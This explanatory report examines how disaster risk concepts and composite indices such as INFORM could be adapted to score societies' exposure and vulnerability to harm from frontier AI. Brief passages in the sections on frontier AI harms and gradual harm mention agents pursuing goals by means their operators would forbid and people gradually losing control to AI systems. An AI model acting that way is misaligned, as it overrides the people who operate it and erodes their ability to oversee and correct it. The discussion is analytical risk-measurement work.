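# Adapting disaster risk indicators to measure societal harm from frontier AI

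## How disaster risk is divided and measured

Governments, aid agencies and researchers use disaster risk indicators to compare how much harm floods, epidemics, wars and other shocks could do in different places. An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, such as hospital beds per person for a country's ability to treat the injured. A composite index combines many indicators into one score, so that a donor or a ministry can rank countries and see what puts each of them in danger. Researchers have begun to ask whether the same method could work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems and agents that run on them. Whether it could depends partly on what the method measures for disasters and partly on the kinds of harm AI might do to a society.

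### The parts of disaster risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), whose glossary the UN General Assembly adopted in February 2017. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines the term as the loss that could occur in a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". We can illustrate these four words with a town of 20,000 people on a river that sometimes floods.

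UNDRR's *Hazard* defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt a society or degrade the environment. Each hazard has a location, an intensity, a frequency and a probability. For the town, the hazard is the flood, which an engineer might specify as a metre of water over the low-lying streets, with a 1% chance in any year. The definition also includes technological hazards such as dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills, and PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a guide on UNDRR's public information site, lists cyberhazards alongside them. UNDRR excludes armed conflict, which it assigns to international humanitarian law and national legislation.

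Exposure is whatever the water can reach. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) lists people, infrastructure, housing and "other tangible human assets located in hazard-prone areas", and suggests counting them. Suppose 5,000 of the townspeople live on the low ground, where the clinic and the main bridge also stand. The other 15,000 live uphill and are not exposed to the water.

Vulnerability means the conditions that make those 5,000 people more likely to be harmed. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) includes physical, social, economic and environmental conditions. Some families live in single-storey houses of unfired brick, some residents are too old or ill to leave quickly, and many have no savings or insurance. These conditions can matter more than the force of the event. On 22 December 2003, an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 in central California killed two people. Four days later, an earthquake of magnitude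 6.6 in southeast Iran killed about 25,000. Because the two earthquakes were nearly the same size, the difference in deaths must be due to the buildings and the people inside them.

Coping capacity is what the town can do during the flood and in the weeks after. UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) describes it as the ability of people, organisations and systems to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. Here that means a siren, boats, trained crews, spare hospital beds and money for relief. PreventionWeb points out that even poor and vulnerable people have capacities, so coping capacity isn't simply the reverse of vulnerability. For example, people on the town's poorest street may all know which neighbours need carrying out.

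Adaptive capacity takes effect over years. The IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, describes it as the ability to adjust to possible damage, use opportunities and respond to consequences. A town with high adaptive capacity can move its clinic to higher ground, rewrite its building rules and train engineers to enforce them. Adaptive capacity overlaps with coping capacity, since responding to consequences could count as either, and index builders differ over whether to score the two separately.

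### What the multiplication sign means

A short formula usually accompanies these terms, and PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* gives it in the common form:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Capacity has no term of its own here. Some authors fold it into vulnerability, and others add it as a further factor.

The formula can be applied literally to the river town. The flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would reach 5,000 people. Suppose that one in five of them would lose their home. Then 0.01 × 5,000 × 0.2 = 10, so an average of ten people a year would be made homeless over a very long time. The number would be zero in nearly every year and 1,000 about once a century. Risk modellers for insurers or governments do a longer version of this calculation that covers floods of many sizes. The PreventionWeb guide to hazards explains that they also simulate thousands or tens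 of thousands of plausible events, because the historical record is too short to contain the rarest and worst ones.

Most risk indices are built from scores for such things as poverty or the quality of government, and the product of three scores has no unit. A country with a score of 6 does not necessarily have twice the expected deaths of a country with a score of 3. But because the factors are multiplied, each one scales the others, and a zero in any of them makes the total zero. A violent flood in an empty valley therefore carries no risk to people, whereas adding the factors would still give the valley a high score.

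The factors multiplied in the disaster risk formula are not necessarily independent. Poor families often settle on flood plains because the land is cheap, so exposure and vulnerability rise together, and a levee that protects one district can make the water deeper and faster in the next. For these reasons, many disaster researchers treat the formula more as a reminder of what to look at than as a calculation. UNDRR defines risk only as "a function" of the parts, without specifying the function's form.

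### From concept to score: the INFORM Risk Index

Turning the formula into something a donor can use means choosing indicators, putting them on one scale and combining them. The INFORM Risk Index is a well-documented example. The European Commission and the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together the UN's humanitarian agencies and their partners, launched it in 2014. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has led the scientific work since then, and the UN Development Programme took over as coordinator in January 2026, according to INFORM. INFORM released its latest dataset in mid-2026. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, counted 191 countries and 74 indicators in the 2024 edition. The index still covered 191 countries in 2026.

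The index gives each country a single score, which splits into three dimensions. Each dimension splits into two categories, each category into components, and each component into indicators.

| Dimension | Categories | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and exposure | Natural hazards; human hazards | The people whom floods, earthquakes, conflict and other hazards can reach |
| Vulnerability | Socio-economic vulnerability; vulnerable groups | Weaknesses of individuals and households, such as poverty or displacement |
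| Lack of coping capacity | Institutional; infrastructure | Weaknesses of the state and of the services needed for response and recovery |

River flooding shows how scores are combined across these levels. For its 2024 edition, INFORM (2024) adopted maps that divide the world into one-kilometre squares and show how far rivers would spread in floods of six sizes, from those expected once in 10 years to those expected once in 500. Analysts lay these over a population map to estimate how many people the floods would reach. They then normalise the result, which means converting it to a scale from 0 to 10 on which a higher number is always worse. The flood score is combined with the scores for earthquakes, cyclones and other natural hazards to form the natural category, which is combined with the human category to form the first dimension. Coping capacity is scored as a lack of capacity, so that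 a higher number is worse there too.

At the last step INFORM multiplies the three dimension scores and takes the cube root:

Risk = (Hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × (Vulnerability)^(1/3) × (Lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

A country with scores of 8, 4 and 2 would get 4, which is the cube root of 64 (8 × 4 × 2). An ordinary average would give 4.7. In 2024 Singapore scored 0.7, Germany 2.4, the Philippines 5.3 and the Central African Republic 8.7.

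Unlike the textbook formula, INFORM merges hazard and exposure into one dimension. INFORM's *Methodology* explains that without physical exposure there is no risk, "no matter how severe the hazard event is". In practice, an aid agency can learn little from a flood map until it is combined with a population map. The merged dimension represents the load a community would have to bear. It also includes physical vulnerability, such as the weakness of houses against wind, because this changes from one hazard to another. The other two dimensions contain only indicators that do not depend on the hazard. A country's poverty, for example, counts the same in an earthquake as in an epidemic, so INFORM can use one set of figures for all hazards. This works only if the same weaknesses matter whatever the hazard.

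The human hazards category is especially relevant to AI because it sets a precedent for scoring harm that people do deliberately, even though nobody can estimate a return period for a war as they would for a flood. UNDRR's definition of hazard excludes armed conflict, but INFORM counts it and gives human hazards the same weight as natural ones within the dimension. It has practical grounds for doing so, since displacement, conflict, violence or political instability drive more than 70% of the crises its partners track, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Ten years of INFORM* (2024).

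The choice of indicators is a compromise, because INFORM seeks data that are reliable, open, regularly updated and available worldwide, and it reports that existing data cannot describe some components at all. Its categories also reflect its users' needs. UNICEF and the World Food Programme may look mainly at vulnerable groups, while UNDRR may focus more on institutions.

Those users want the index for decisions about prevention and preparedness. The Centre for Humanitarian Data reports that the European Commission's humanitarian department uses INFORM's products when it allocates funding. The World Health Organization has built a related INFORM index of epidemic risk into a tool that helps countries judge how ready they are. The main index shows structural conditions. INFORM's *Results and data* describes the index's aim as finding countries at risk from crises "that could overwhelm national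 response capacity". It does not forecast that a crisis will break out in a given month, and INFORM is developing a separate warning product for that.

The separate dimensions are often more informative than the total. Between the 2016 and 2025 editions, the global risk score rose even though coping capacity improved, because exposure and vulnerability grew faster. A reader who saw only the total would have missed the improvement. The total is also easy to misread. BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026) describes the country's ranking as one of preparedness, but its score of 5.3 also reflects typhoons and earthquakes, which no government can prevent.

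### Three other indices

The WorldRiskIndex, published in the annual WorldRiskReport, multiplies exposure by vulnerability. WorldRiskReport's *Methodological Notes of the WorldRiskIndex* (2021) describes a version in which exposure is the share of a population within reach of earthquakes, cyclones, floods, droughts and sea-level rise, with droughts and sea-level rise given half weight. Vulnerability is the average of susceptibility, lack of coping capacity and lack of adaptive capacity. Doctors, hospital beds and insurance are the indicators of coping capacity, while literacy, school enrolment and health spending are among the indicators of adaptive capacity. The index omits some indicators that many experts considered highly relevant, including the existence of national early warning systems, because too few countries had data.

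The University of Notre Dame's ND-GAIN Country Index scores countries on their vulnerability to climate change and their readiness to adapt to it.

Germanwatch's *Climate Risk Index*, formerly the Global Climate Risk Index, ranks countries by the deaths, economic losses and numbers of people affected in past extreme weather, each in absolute and relative terms. For the latest edition, its compilers could draw on more than 9,700 events between 1995 and 2024, which killed over 832,000 people, according to PreventionWeb's *Climate risk index 2026*. The index has no separate scores for hazard, exposure or vulnerability. Because it records only past losses, a country that has been lucky for thirty years will look safe.

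### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI models can write software, answer expert questions and hold conversations. As agents, they can also carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. These abilities could harm society in several ways. Attackers can use the models to find and exploit flaws in the software of hospitals, banks or power grids. Someone trying to make a pathogen or a poison gas could get help with steps that used to require years of training. Governments, companies or criminals can run manipulation campaigns that tailor persuasive messages to each recipient and produce them by the million. Agents can also do damage that nobody ordered, when they misread an instruction or pursue a goal by means their operators would have forbidden.

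Other harms would build up slowly. Employers may replace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs. People and institutions may depend on AI so heavily that they lose the skill to manage without it. A technical fault or a supplier's decision could then halt a public service.

UNDRR's *Disaster* distinguishes sudden-onset disasters, such as chemical explosions and critical infrastructure failures, from slow-onset ones, such as drought and sea-level rise. An attack on a power grid would be sudden-onset, while mass job loss is closer to a drought, which has no clear first day. However, the catalogues of dated events that modellers rely on generally cover hazards that arrive quickly, according to PreventionWeb's guide.

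### Incident, hazard and disaster in the OECD's terms

Governments have also started to agree on terms for AI harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) compares more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws and proposes a set of linked definitions. Perset and Aranda wrote it for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.

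An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections, property, communities or the environment. Misuse counts, whether intentional or not. An incident is serious if, for example, somebody dies or infrastructure is severely and irreversibly disrupted, and many small incidents may add up to a serious one.

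The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and counts near misses as hazards. It uses "hazard" for potential harm and "incident" for harm that has happened. In disaster science, by contrast, a flood is a hazard both before it arrives and while it is destroying houses. Anyone who uses a database of AI hazards and incidents in a disaster risk formula has to allow for this difference, because a record of incidents already reflects who was exposed and how vulnerable they were.

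The OECD's draft defines a serious incident as an AI disaster if it disrupts "the functioning of a community or a society" and could "test or exceed" the ability of the people affected to cope unaided. Perset and Aranda state that they based this definition on those that UNDRR and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies use for disasters such as floods and earthquakes. UNDRR's definition also refers to a serious disruption of "the functioning of a community or a society", and the phrase "test or exceed" appears in its notes.

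The OECD's definition keeps UNDRR's description of the outcome but drops its account of the causes, in which disasters come about through hazardous events "interacting with conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity". Of these three conditions, the OECD keeps only capacity, as the threshold that separates a disaster from a serious incident. Whether an event counts as a disaster therefore still depends on the society as well as on the AI system. If an AI-assisted attack shut down the computers of several hospitals, a country with spare beds, paper records and staff who still knew how to use them might experience only a serious incident. The same attack could be a disaster in a country without these resources.

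## Conceptual arguments for and against applying the division to AI

Three works published between 2018 and 2024 apply the vocabulary of disaster risk, or something close to it, to AI. All three argue that a model's capabilities only partly determine how much harm it causes. Because they offer definitions, causal chains and examples but no measurements, they can show that dividing AI risk this way makes sense, but not that anyone could score the parts.

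### The case for transfer

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wanted AI researchers to borrow the tools that engineers use in other dangerous industries. They start from the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and then add a divisor:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a company that fears a supplier will leak its data. The company can reduce the hazard by choosing a more trustworthy supplier, its exposure by keeping the supplier out of rooms where it stores sensitive data, or its vulnerability by encrypting the data so that a thief could not read it. They call the equation "notional" and write that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so they do not intend it as arithmetic. But because the equation divides by the ability to cope, risk grows without limit as that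 ability shrinks towards zero. They think that people who lost control of a powerful AI system might have no ability to cope at all.

However, when Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the equation to AI research, the vulnerable party is often the AI system. They classify work that helps models withstand hostile inputs as reducing vulnerability, and work on giving models the right goals as reducing the hazard. An index of societal harm would need to apply the same terms to hospitals, courts and workers.

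In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) put society at the centre of their analysis of existential risk, meaning risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They object that researchers concentrate on spectacular hazards, such as a superintelligent machine, and neglect weaknesses that would let a smaller shock do as much damage. In their terms, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and exposure is the "reaction surface" between the two.

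Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, such as the lack of effective global institutions, or from negligence, such as security flaws in chips used in computers worldwide. Some are intentional, as when an intelligence service finds a software flaw and keeps it secret to exploit it later. They argue that AI, through unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda, could damage cooperation so badly that governments would struggle to deal with any other danger, even if none of these trends was a catastrophe in itself.

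*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a potentially harmful use, an initial harm and the wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients). The initial harm occurs if a message gets the criminal into an arms manufacturer's files. The wider impact follows if a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon.

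A society can intervene before each of the later steps. Avoidance makes the misuse harder, for instance by hiding employees' contact details. Defence, such as staff training, makes the misuse less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the consequences, for instance if the company has planted misleading documents among the real ones. In disaster terms, defence reduces vulnerability and remedy is a form of coping. Avoidance has no counterpart for floods, because there is no perpetrator to deter.

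Bernardi and colleagues think these measures will matter more as controls on the models themselves weaken. They cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They also cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses similar reasoning to draft indicators.

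Context clearly matters as well as capability, but it is less clear whether hazard, exposure and vulnerability behave for AI as they do for floods. Floods are not aimed at particular people, they cover an area that can be mapped, and they have a beginning and an end. Past floods help to predict future ones. Exposure to a flood brings no benefit, and resources such as boats and hospital beds reduce the harm. These properties are all weaker for AI, though each still holds for some kinds of AI harm.

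### Hazards that choose their targets

Floods follow rainfall and terrain, whereas people planning an AI-assisted cyberattack can study the defences and pick the weakest target. The nearest disaster parallel is terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security promoted a product of its own:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that these numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that the resulting scores cannot be used to work out how best to spend a defence budget. The formula also leaves out correlations between its terms. Suppose a ferry terminal holds 100 people on half of all days and nobody on the rest, any attack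 would kill everyone there, and attackers strike on 2% of the busy days and never on the empty ones. The average threat is 1% and the average consequence is 50 deaths, so the formula gives half a death per day, when the true average is one.

Cox objected mainly to treating an intelligent attacker's choices as random. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example that can be pictured as two port cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success in city A and a 60% chance in city B. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which would cut the deaths to 200,000 in whichever city is attacked. The attackers can strike only once and will choose the city where success looks more likely. Based on the defender's information,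 that city is B, so the formula gives A a threat of zero and the defender spends the whole budget on B.

But the attackers may do some research first. If they can find out whether an attack on B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it would not and attack A instead. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. The last column uses Brown and Cox's assumption that attackers choose A if they find that both attacks would work.

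| Defence | Attackers learn nothing new | Attackers learn whether B would work | Attackers learn whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The formula leads to the better decision only if the attackers learn nothing useful. AI could make that less common because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, capable models could find and exploit software flaws rapidly. Research that once took a skilled team weeks might become a routine step before any attack.

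Attackers can also read the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attackers avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. They choose the third, which makes the ranking wrong because they used it. A published index of countries' vulnerability to AI-assisted attack could become wrong in the same way.

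Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample cannot show how often the formula gives misleading results in practice.

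Several repairs are possible. Cox suggests models in which the defender predicts the attackers' best reply to each possible defence before choosing one. Brown and Cox suggest picking the defence with the least bad worst case, which in the table means splitting the budget. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) keeps an estimate of threat but lets attackers shift targets as defences change.

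Brown and Cox also recommend that governments spend less effort on guessing where attackers will strike and more on working out which investments would best keep infrastructure running. This is probably the most useful advice for a country index. It weakens the case for a threat score and strengthens the case for measuring whether a society could withstand and recover from an attack, whoever the attackers were.

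### Harm without a footprint

Nobody can map AI-assisted fraud the way they map a flood, because a scammer can reach anyone with a phone or an email address. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fraud and Phishing Attacks Surge Globally* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, cites a worldwide report from the communications vendor Infobip in which detected fraud threats rose by 77% and phishing attacks by 94%. These figures illustrate a hazard that isn't confined to one region, but they are weak evidence of how fast fraud is growing, because Infobip has a commercial interest in the subject and detections can rise when detection improves.

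Pandemics are similar because a virus can reach a distant city with a busy airport before it reaches a nearby village. Epidemiologists therefore study networks of travel and contact as well as maps. An equivalent approach for AI would define exposure by the software, suppliers and languages that people use. This fits Liu and colleagues' idea of exposure as an interface between hazard and vulnerability. One indicator might be the share of a country's hospitals that rely on the same cloud provider.

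Countries would remain a sensible unit for the other parts of the formula, because police, courts and health services are mostly national. But if a service fails in a data centre abroad, the countries that depend on it may be unable to repair it themselves, even if they score highly on coping capacity.

### Records that go out of date

Engineers estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from decades of river measurements. Climate change is making those records less reliable, but they still help. Frontier AI has no long record, and new models may change attackers' capabilities within months.

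An old record can also point to the wrong weakness, as another of Brown and Cox's invented examples shows. Attacks of type A have succeeded 505 times out of 1,100, or 46% of the time. Attacks of type B have succeeded 110 times out of 1,011, or 11%. A defender who saw only these totals would strengthen the defences against A. However, elite attackers made most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers made nearly all of the type B ones:

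| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B is easier for both groups. If better defences against A push attackers towards B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. AI could also change the mix of attackers. If a model gave ordinary criminals the skills of elite ones, success rates from earlier years would be a poor guide even if nobody changed the defences.

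The nuclear industry also had few past accidents to study. Its engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break a possible accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and estimate the probability of each. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), a group led from the organisation SaferAI, take a related approach to AI. They built nine models of cyber risk that relate how much an AI system helps attackers to its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

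Where historical data is missing, explicit assumptions are a better basis for estimating risk than extrapolation from old incidents, because other researchers can inspect each assumption and update it when a new model appears. But the resulting estimate is only as good as the assumptions. An engineer can test a pump under working conditions, whereas a model that does well on a hacking benchmark may do better or worse against a real network with people defending it.

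### Harm that is not an event

Bernardi and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control to AI. Institutions hand over decisions one at a time because the AI system seems cheaper or better in each case. Eventually AI systems make high-stakes decisions in companies, governments and armies, and people can no longer check them effectively. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and the disaster would have no obvious date to record.

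Drought also sets in gradually, but meteorologists can compare rainfall with its long-run average and declare a drought when the shortfall passes a threshold. A slow hazard can therefore fit into a risk index if there is an identifiable quantity to track. For dependence on AI, that quantity might be the share of high-stakes decisions that no human reviews, or the number of days a public service could run without its AI supplier. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, as it is for drought.

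Cascades are more difficult to represent in an index. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that disruption from AI may come as "a cascade of various harms" instead of distinct events. Liu and colleagues describe one such cascade, in which unemployment and propaganda lead to failed international cooperation. An index could score unemployment and distrust separately, but adding or multiplying the scores would not represent one causing the other.

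UNDRR studied cascades in a 2023 report on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe. According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, the report defines these hazards by their combination with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. This definition helps in choosing scenarios to examine, but estimating the likelihood of each link in a cascade is much harder.

### Exposure that people want

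People may live on a flood plain for its cheap land or fertile soil, but they gain nothing when their homes flood. With AI, the benefit and the exposure often come from the same decision. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may diagnose patients faster, but it also becomes exposed to the system's errors and outages. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in limiting what models can do. Removing knowledge of virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but also students and scientists working on diseases.

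If an index counted all AI use as exposure, a country with little electricity would look very safe, and a government could improve its score by banning useful software. The index would also leave out AI's contribution to defence. A system that finds and fixes security flaws before attackers use them could lower a country's vulnerability while raising its exposure.

Industrial accidents are the closest parallel, because a chemical plant may employ the same people an explosion would kill. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that the plant's owners can reduce the risk by using less dangerous chemicals, building it far from homes or giving workers protective clothing, none of which requires giving up the plant.

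For AI, the best fix is probably to measure exposure by dependence without a fallback instead of by use. A hospital whose radiologists can still read scans themselves would then score better than one that has dismissed its radiologists, even if both use the same AI system. Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation takes the spread of AI as given, which suggests that a fair index would compare how much harm societies would suffer at the same level of spread. The index could report the benefits of AI separately, so that readers don't mistake a low exposure score for a recommendation to avoid AI.

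### Harm that coping cannot reduce

Disaster indices include coping capacity because it can change the outcome, but in the most extreme AI scenarios it might not. Hendrycks and Mazeika express this by dividing by a coping capacity of zero, which makes the risk "limitlessly great". This conveys how serious they think the danger is, but it can't be used to compare countries, because they would all have the same infinite score.

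INFORM's scale has the opposite problem. Because of the cube root, if a country's lack of coping capacity worsened from 5 to the maximum of 10, its total risk would rise by only about 26%. An index built this way would understate the difference between a weak emergency service and a complete loss of control.

Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes our part of space uninhabitable. The only sensible policy is to prevent such hazards from arising. A severe pandemic is a less extreme case. After a flood, neighbouring countries can send boats and doctors, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic many countries that might have sent masks and ventilators needed them at home. A country's own hospitals could still save lives.

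An index could therefore cover the harms that societies would survive and could handle well or badly, and leave the prevention of uncontrollable AI to a separate assessment of models and their developers. The boundary would not always be clear, because coping capacity could also matter in a gradual loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues include among their remedies for this a government agency that removes harmful AI systems from important roles, as competition authorities intervene against harmful corporate decisions. This would work only while people still had the power to enforce it, so coping capacity could matter a great deal at first but would stop mattering once they lost that power.

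### Human responses as a fourth part of risk

Even good indicators of hazard, exposure and vulnerability can miss the effects of how people respond to a risk. The climate risk framework in the IPCC's special reports does not include human responses as a determinant of risk, according to Carbon Brief's *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change*. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) adds response as a fourth determinant, because measures to limit climate change or adapt to it can do harm as well as good.

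The idea that responses to a risk can themselves add risk applies well to AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that as AI systems' work becomes too complex for people to check, institutions may turn to AI auditors, which would increase the dependence on AI that auditing was supposed to control. Liu and colleagues give the example of governments that use AI surveillance to stop anyone from engineering a pandemic. The same surveillance could help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, and could destabilize nuclear deterrence by revealing where rivals keep their weapons.

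Response, the fourth term, would be harder to turn into an indicator. Coping and adaptive capacity describe what a society could do, so assessors can measure them in advance by counting hospital beds or trained staff, but nobody knows how the society will actually respond until it does. A response can also raise or lower risk, so in a formula that multiplies the terms, it would have to be a factor that is sometimes above one and sometimes below. For now, response is more useful as a question to ask about each proposed safeguard than as another scored indicator.

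### AI and the UN's list of hazards

UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC) maintain a standard list of hazards called the Hazard Information Profiles. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) lists all 281 hazards in the latest edition, and none of them mentions AI. The closest entries are seven cyber hazards: malware, data breaches, denial of service, supply chain attacks, phishing, cyberbullying and advanced persistent threats (attacks by skilled and well-resourced adversaries). The short definitions in PreventionWeb's *Cyber Hazards* (2025) do not mention AI either. The nine societal hazards include civil unrest and financial shocks, but not mass unemployment or political manipulation.

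The rules for inclusion partly explain this. UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) requires a hazard to be able to affect a community, to have measurable components in space and time, and to have preventive and reactive measures available. Phishing qualifies, so a hazard apparently does not need a fixed location. A gradual loss of human oversight might fail the measurement rule, and an AI system that nobody could control might fail the rule about available measures. The list also excludes cascading hazards, complex human processes that do not reduce to a few hazards, and underlying drivers of risk such as climate change.

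An index could treat AI the way the hazard list treats climate change, as a driver of hazards. The list contains heatwaves, floods and droughts, and climate change alters how often and how severely they occur. The index would keep phishing, malware and biological agents as its hazards and estimate how much AI adds to each. This would work reasonably well for deliberate misuse.

It would work less well for accidents. In the 2025 revision, UNDRR and ISC reorganised five older cyber entries, including one on misconfigured software, into four new ones that mostly concern attacks. If an AI agent caused a blackout by mistake, the event would fit under power outages, but that label would not show AI's role. UNDRR uses the list to standardise hazard names in its databases of disaster losses, so those databases are unlikely to show how much damage AI has done unless someone records the cause separately.

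AI could be added to the list, since the new numbering system leaves room for additions and UNDRR and ISC recommend that future reviews look for emerging hazards. But a new entry would cover only the hazard part of the formula. UNDRR and ISC report that nobody has done comparable work to standardise exposure and vulnerability, even for floods and earthquakes, and they recommend setting up a group of experts to do it.

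## How scores are combined, and the dispute over doing so

Even if experts agreed on how to measure exposure and vulnerability to AI, they would still have to combine unlike quantities, such as phishing reports per thousand people, the share of hospitals on one cloud provider and the number of trained incident responders. To produce a single score, they have to fill gaps in the data, deal with extreme values, put everything on one scale, choose weights and pick a rule for averaging. Each choice can change which society looks most at risk. The standard guide, the OECD and JRC's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), says the work owes "more to the craftsmanship of the modeller" than to accepted scientific rules.

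### Gaps and extreme values

No country has data on everything. When a figure is missing, index builders can carry an old one forward, borrow a regional average or predict it from a related figure. In *Index for Risk Management*, which set out INFORM's first methodology, De Groeve, Poljansek and Vernaccini (2014) lacked values for four countries on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. They estimated these from income per head, which explained 88% of the variation in the index among the other countries. The WorldRiskReport team first looks for figures up to ten years old, uses statistical estimates only if it finds none, and drops any country that would need six or more estimates.

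Leaving a missing value blank also affects a country's score, because INFORM averages whichever indicators remain. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek give the example of Luxembourg, which has no figure for adult literacy. Its three other communication indicators average 1.1, so INFORM in effect gives it a literacy score of 1.1, the same as Malaysia, where 95% of adults can read. This does little harm, but a country that kept no records of AI-assisted attacks would in effect be given the average of its other scores, which might be unrelated to attacks.

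Extreme values stretch the scale and can hide differences between other countries. If four countries report 10, 20, 30 and 1,000 attacks, a scale from 0 to 10 that runs from the lowest value to the highest gives them scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, and the differences between the first three nearly vanish. INFORM's analysts look for outliers by measuring how lopsided and heavy-tailed the data are, and by flagging values far outside the range of the middle half of countries. They then set the ends of the scale so that outliers score 0 or 10. For counts of people, they often take logarithms first, which makes differences between small numbers more visible. These adjustments make sense when an outlier is a quirk of the data, but an outlier in AI data might be the first sign of the kind of event the index is meant to warn about.

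### Scales that a fast-growing hazard outruns

The usual way to put indicators on one scale is min-max normalisation:

Score = 10 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If hospitals take 2 days to restore their computers in the best-prepared country and 22 days in the worst-prepared, a country where they take 12 days scores 5 out of 10. Where a higher value is better, as with doctors per person, the analyst subtracts the result from 10 so that a high score always means more risk.

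The scores depend on the minimum and maximum used in the formula. INFORM's analysts take these from ten years of data and hold them fixed, so that a country's scores can be compared across editions. De Groeve and colleagues suggested reviewing them about every five years. That interval suits earthquake hazard and literacy, which change slowly.

It would not suit a hazard that doubles every year. Suppose AI-assisted attacks in the base year range from 0 to 50 per 100,000 people across societies, one society has 40, and the rate then doubles every year everywhere.

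| Year | Attacks per 100,000 | Score on a scale fixed at 0–50 | Score on a scale reset each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 160 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 320 | 10 | 8 |

Attacks have risen eightfold. The fixed scale shows only the first part of the rise because its scores stop at 10, while the reset scale shows no change because the worst-affected society has got worse at the same pace. Analysts could let scores run past 10, but then the society would score 64 in year 4 and this one indicator would outweigh all the others. The OECD also describes taking the minimum and maximum from all years together, but analysts must then recalculate all the earlier scores whenever there is a new minimum or maximum.

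A logarithmic scale works better because it can add one point for each doubling, but it also needs a maximum. The best solution is probably to base the scale on consequences instead of past data. A score of 10 could stand for the attack rate at which hospitals would have to turn emergency patients away, whether or not any country has reached it. The OECD lists distance from a target among its accepted methods, but someone would have to work out what that attack rate is. Benchmarks of AI ability also need to be scaled by consequences, because no model can score above 100%, however dangerous it becomes.

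### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Most index builders give every indicator the same weight. The OECD warns that this may hide the lack of any good reason for the weights, and that some things still count more than others. If one dimension contains ten indicators and another two, the first gets five times the weight of the second. Including two indicators that measure nearly the same thing also counts that thing twice.

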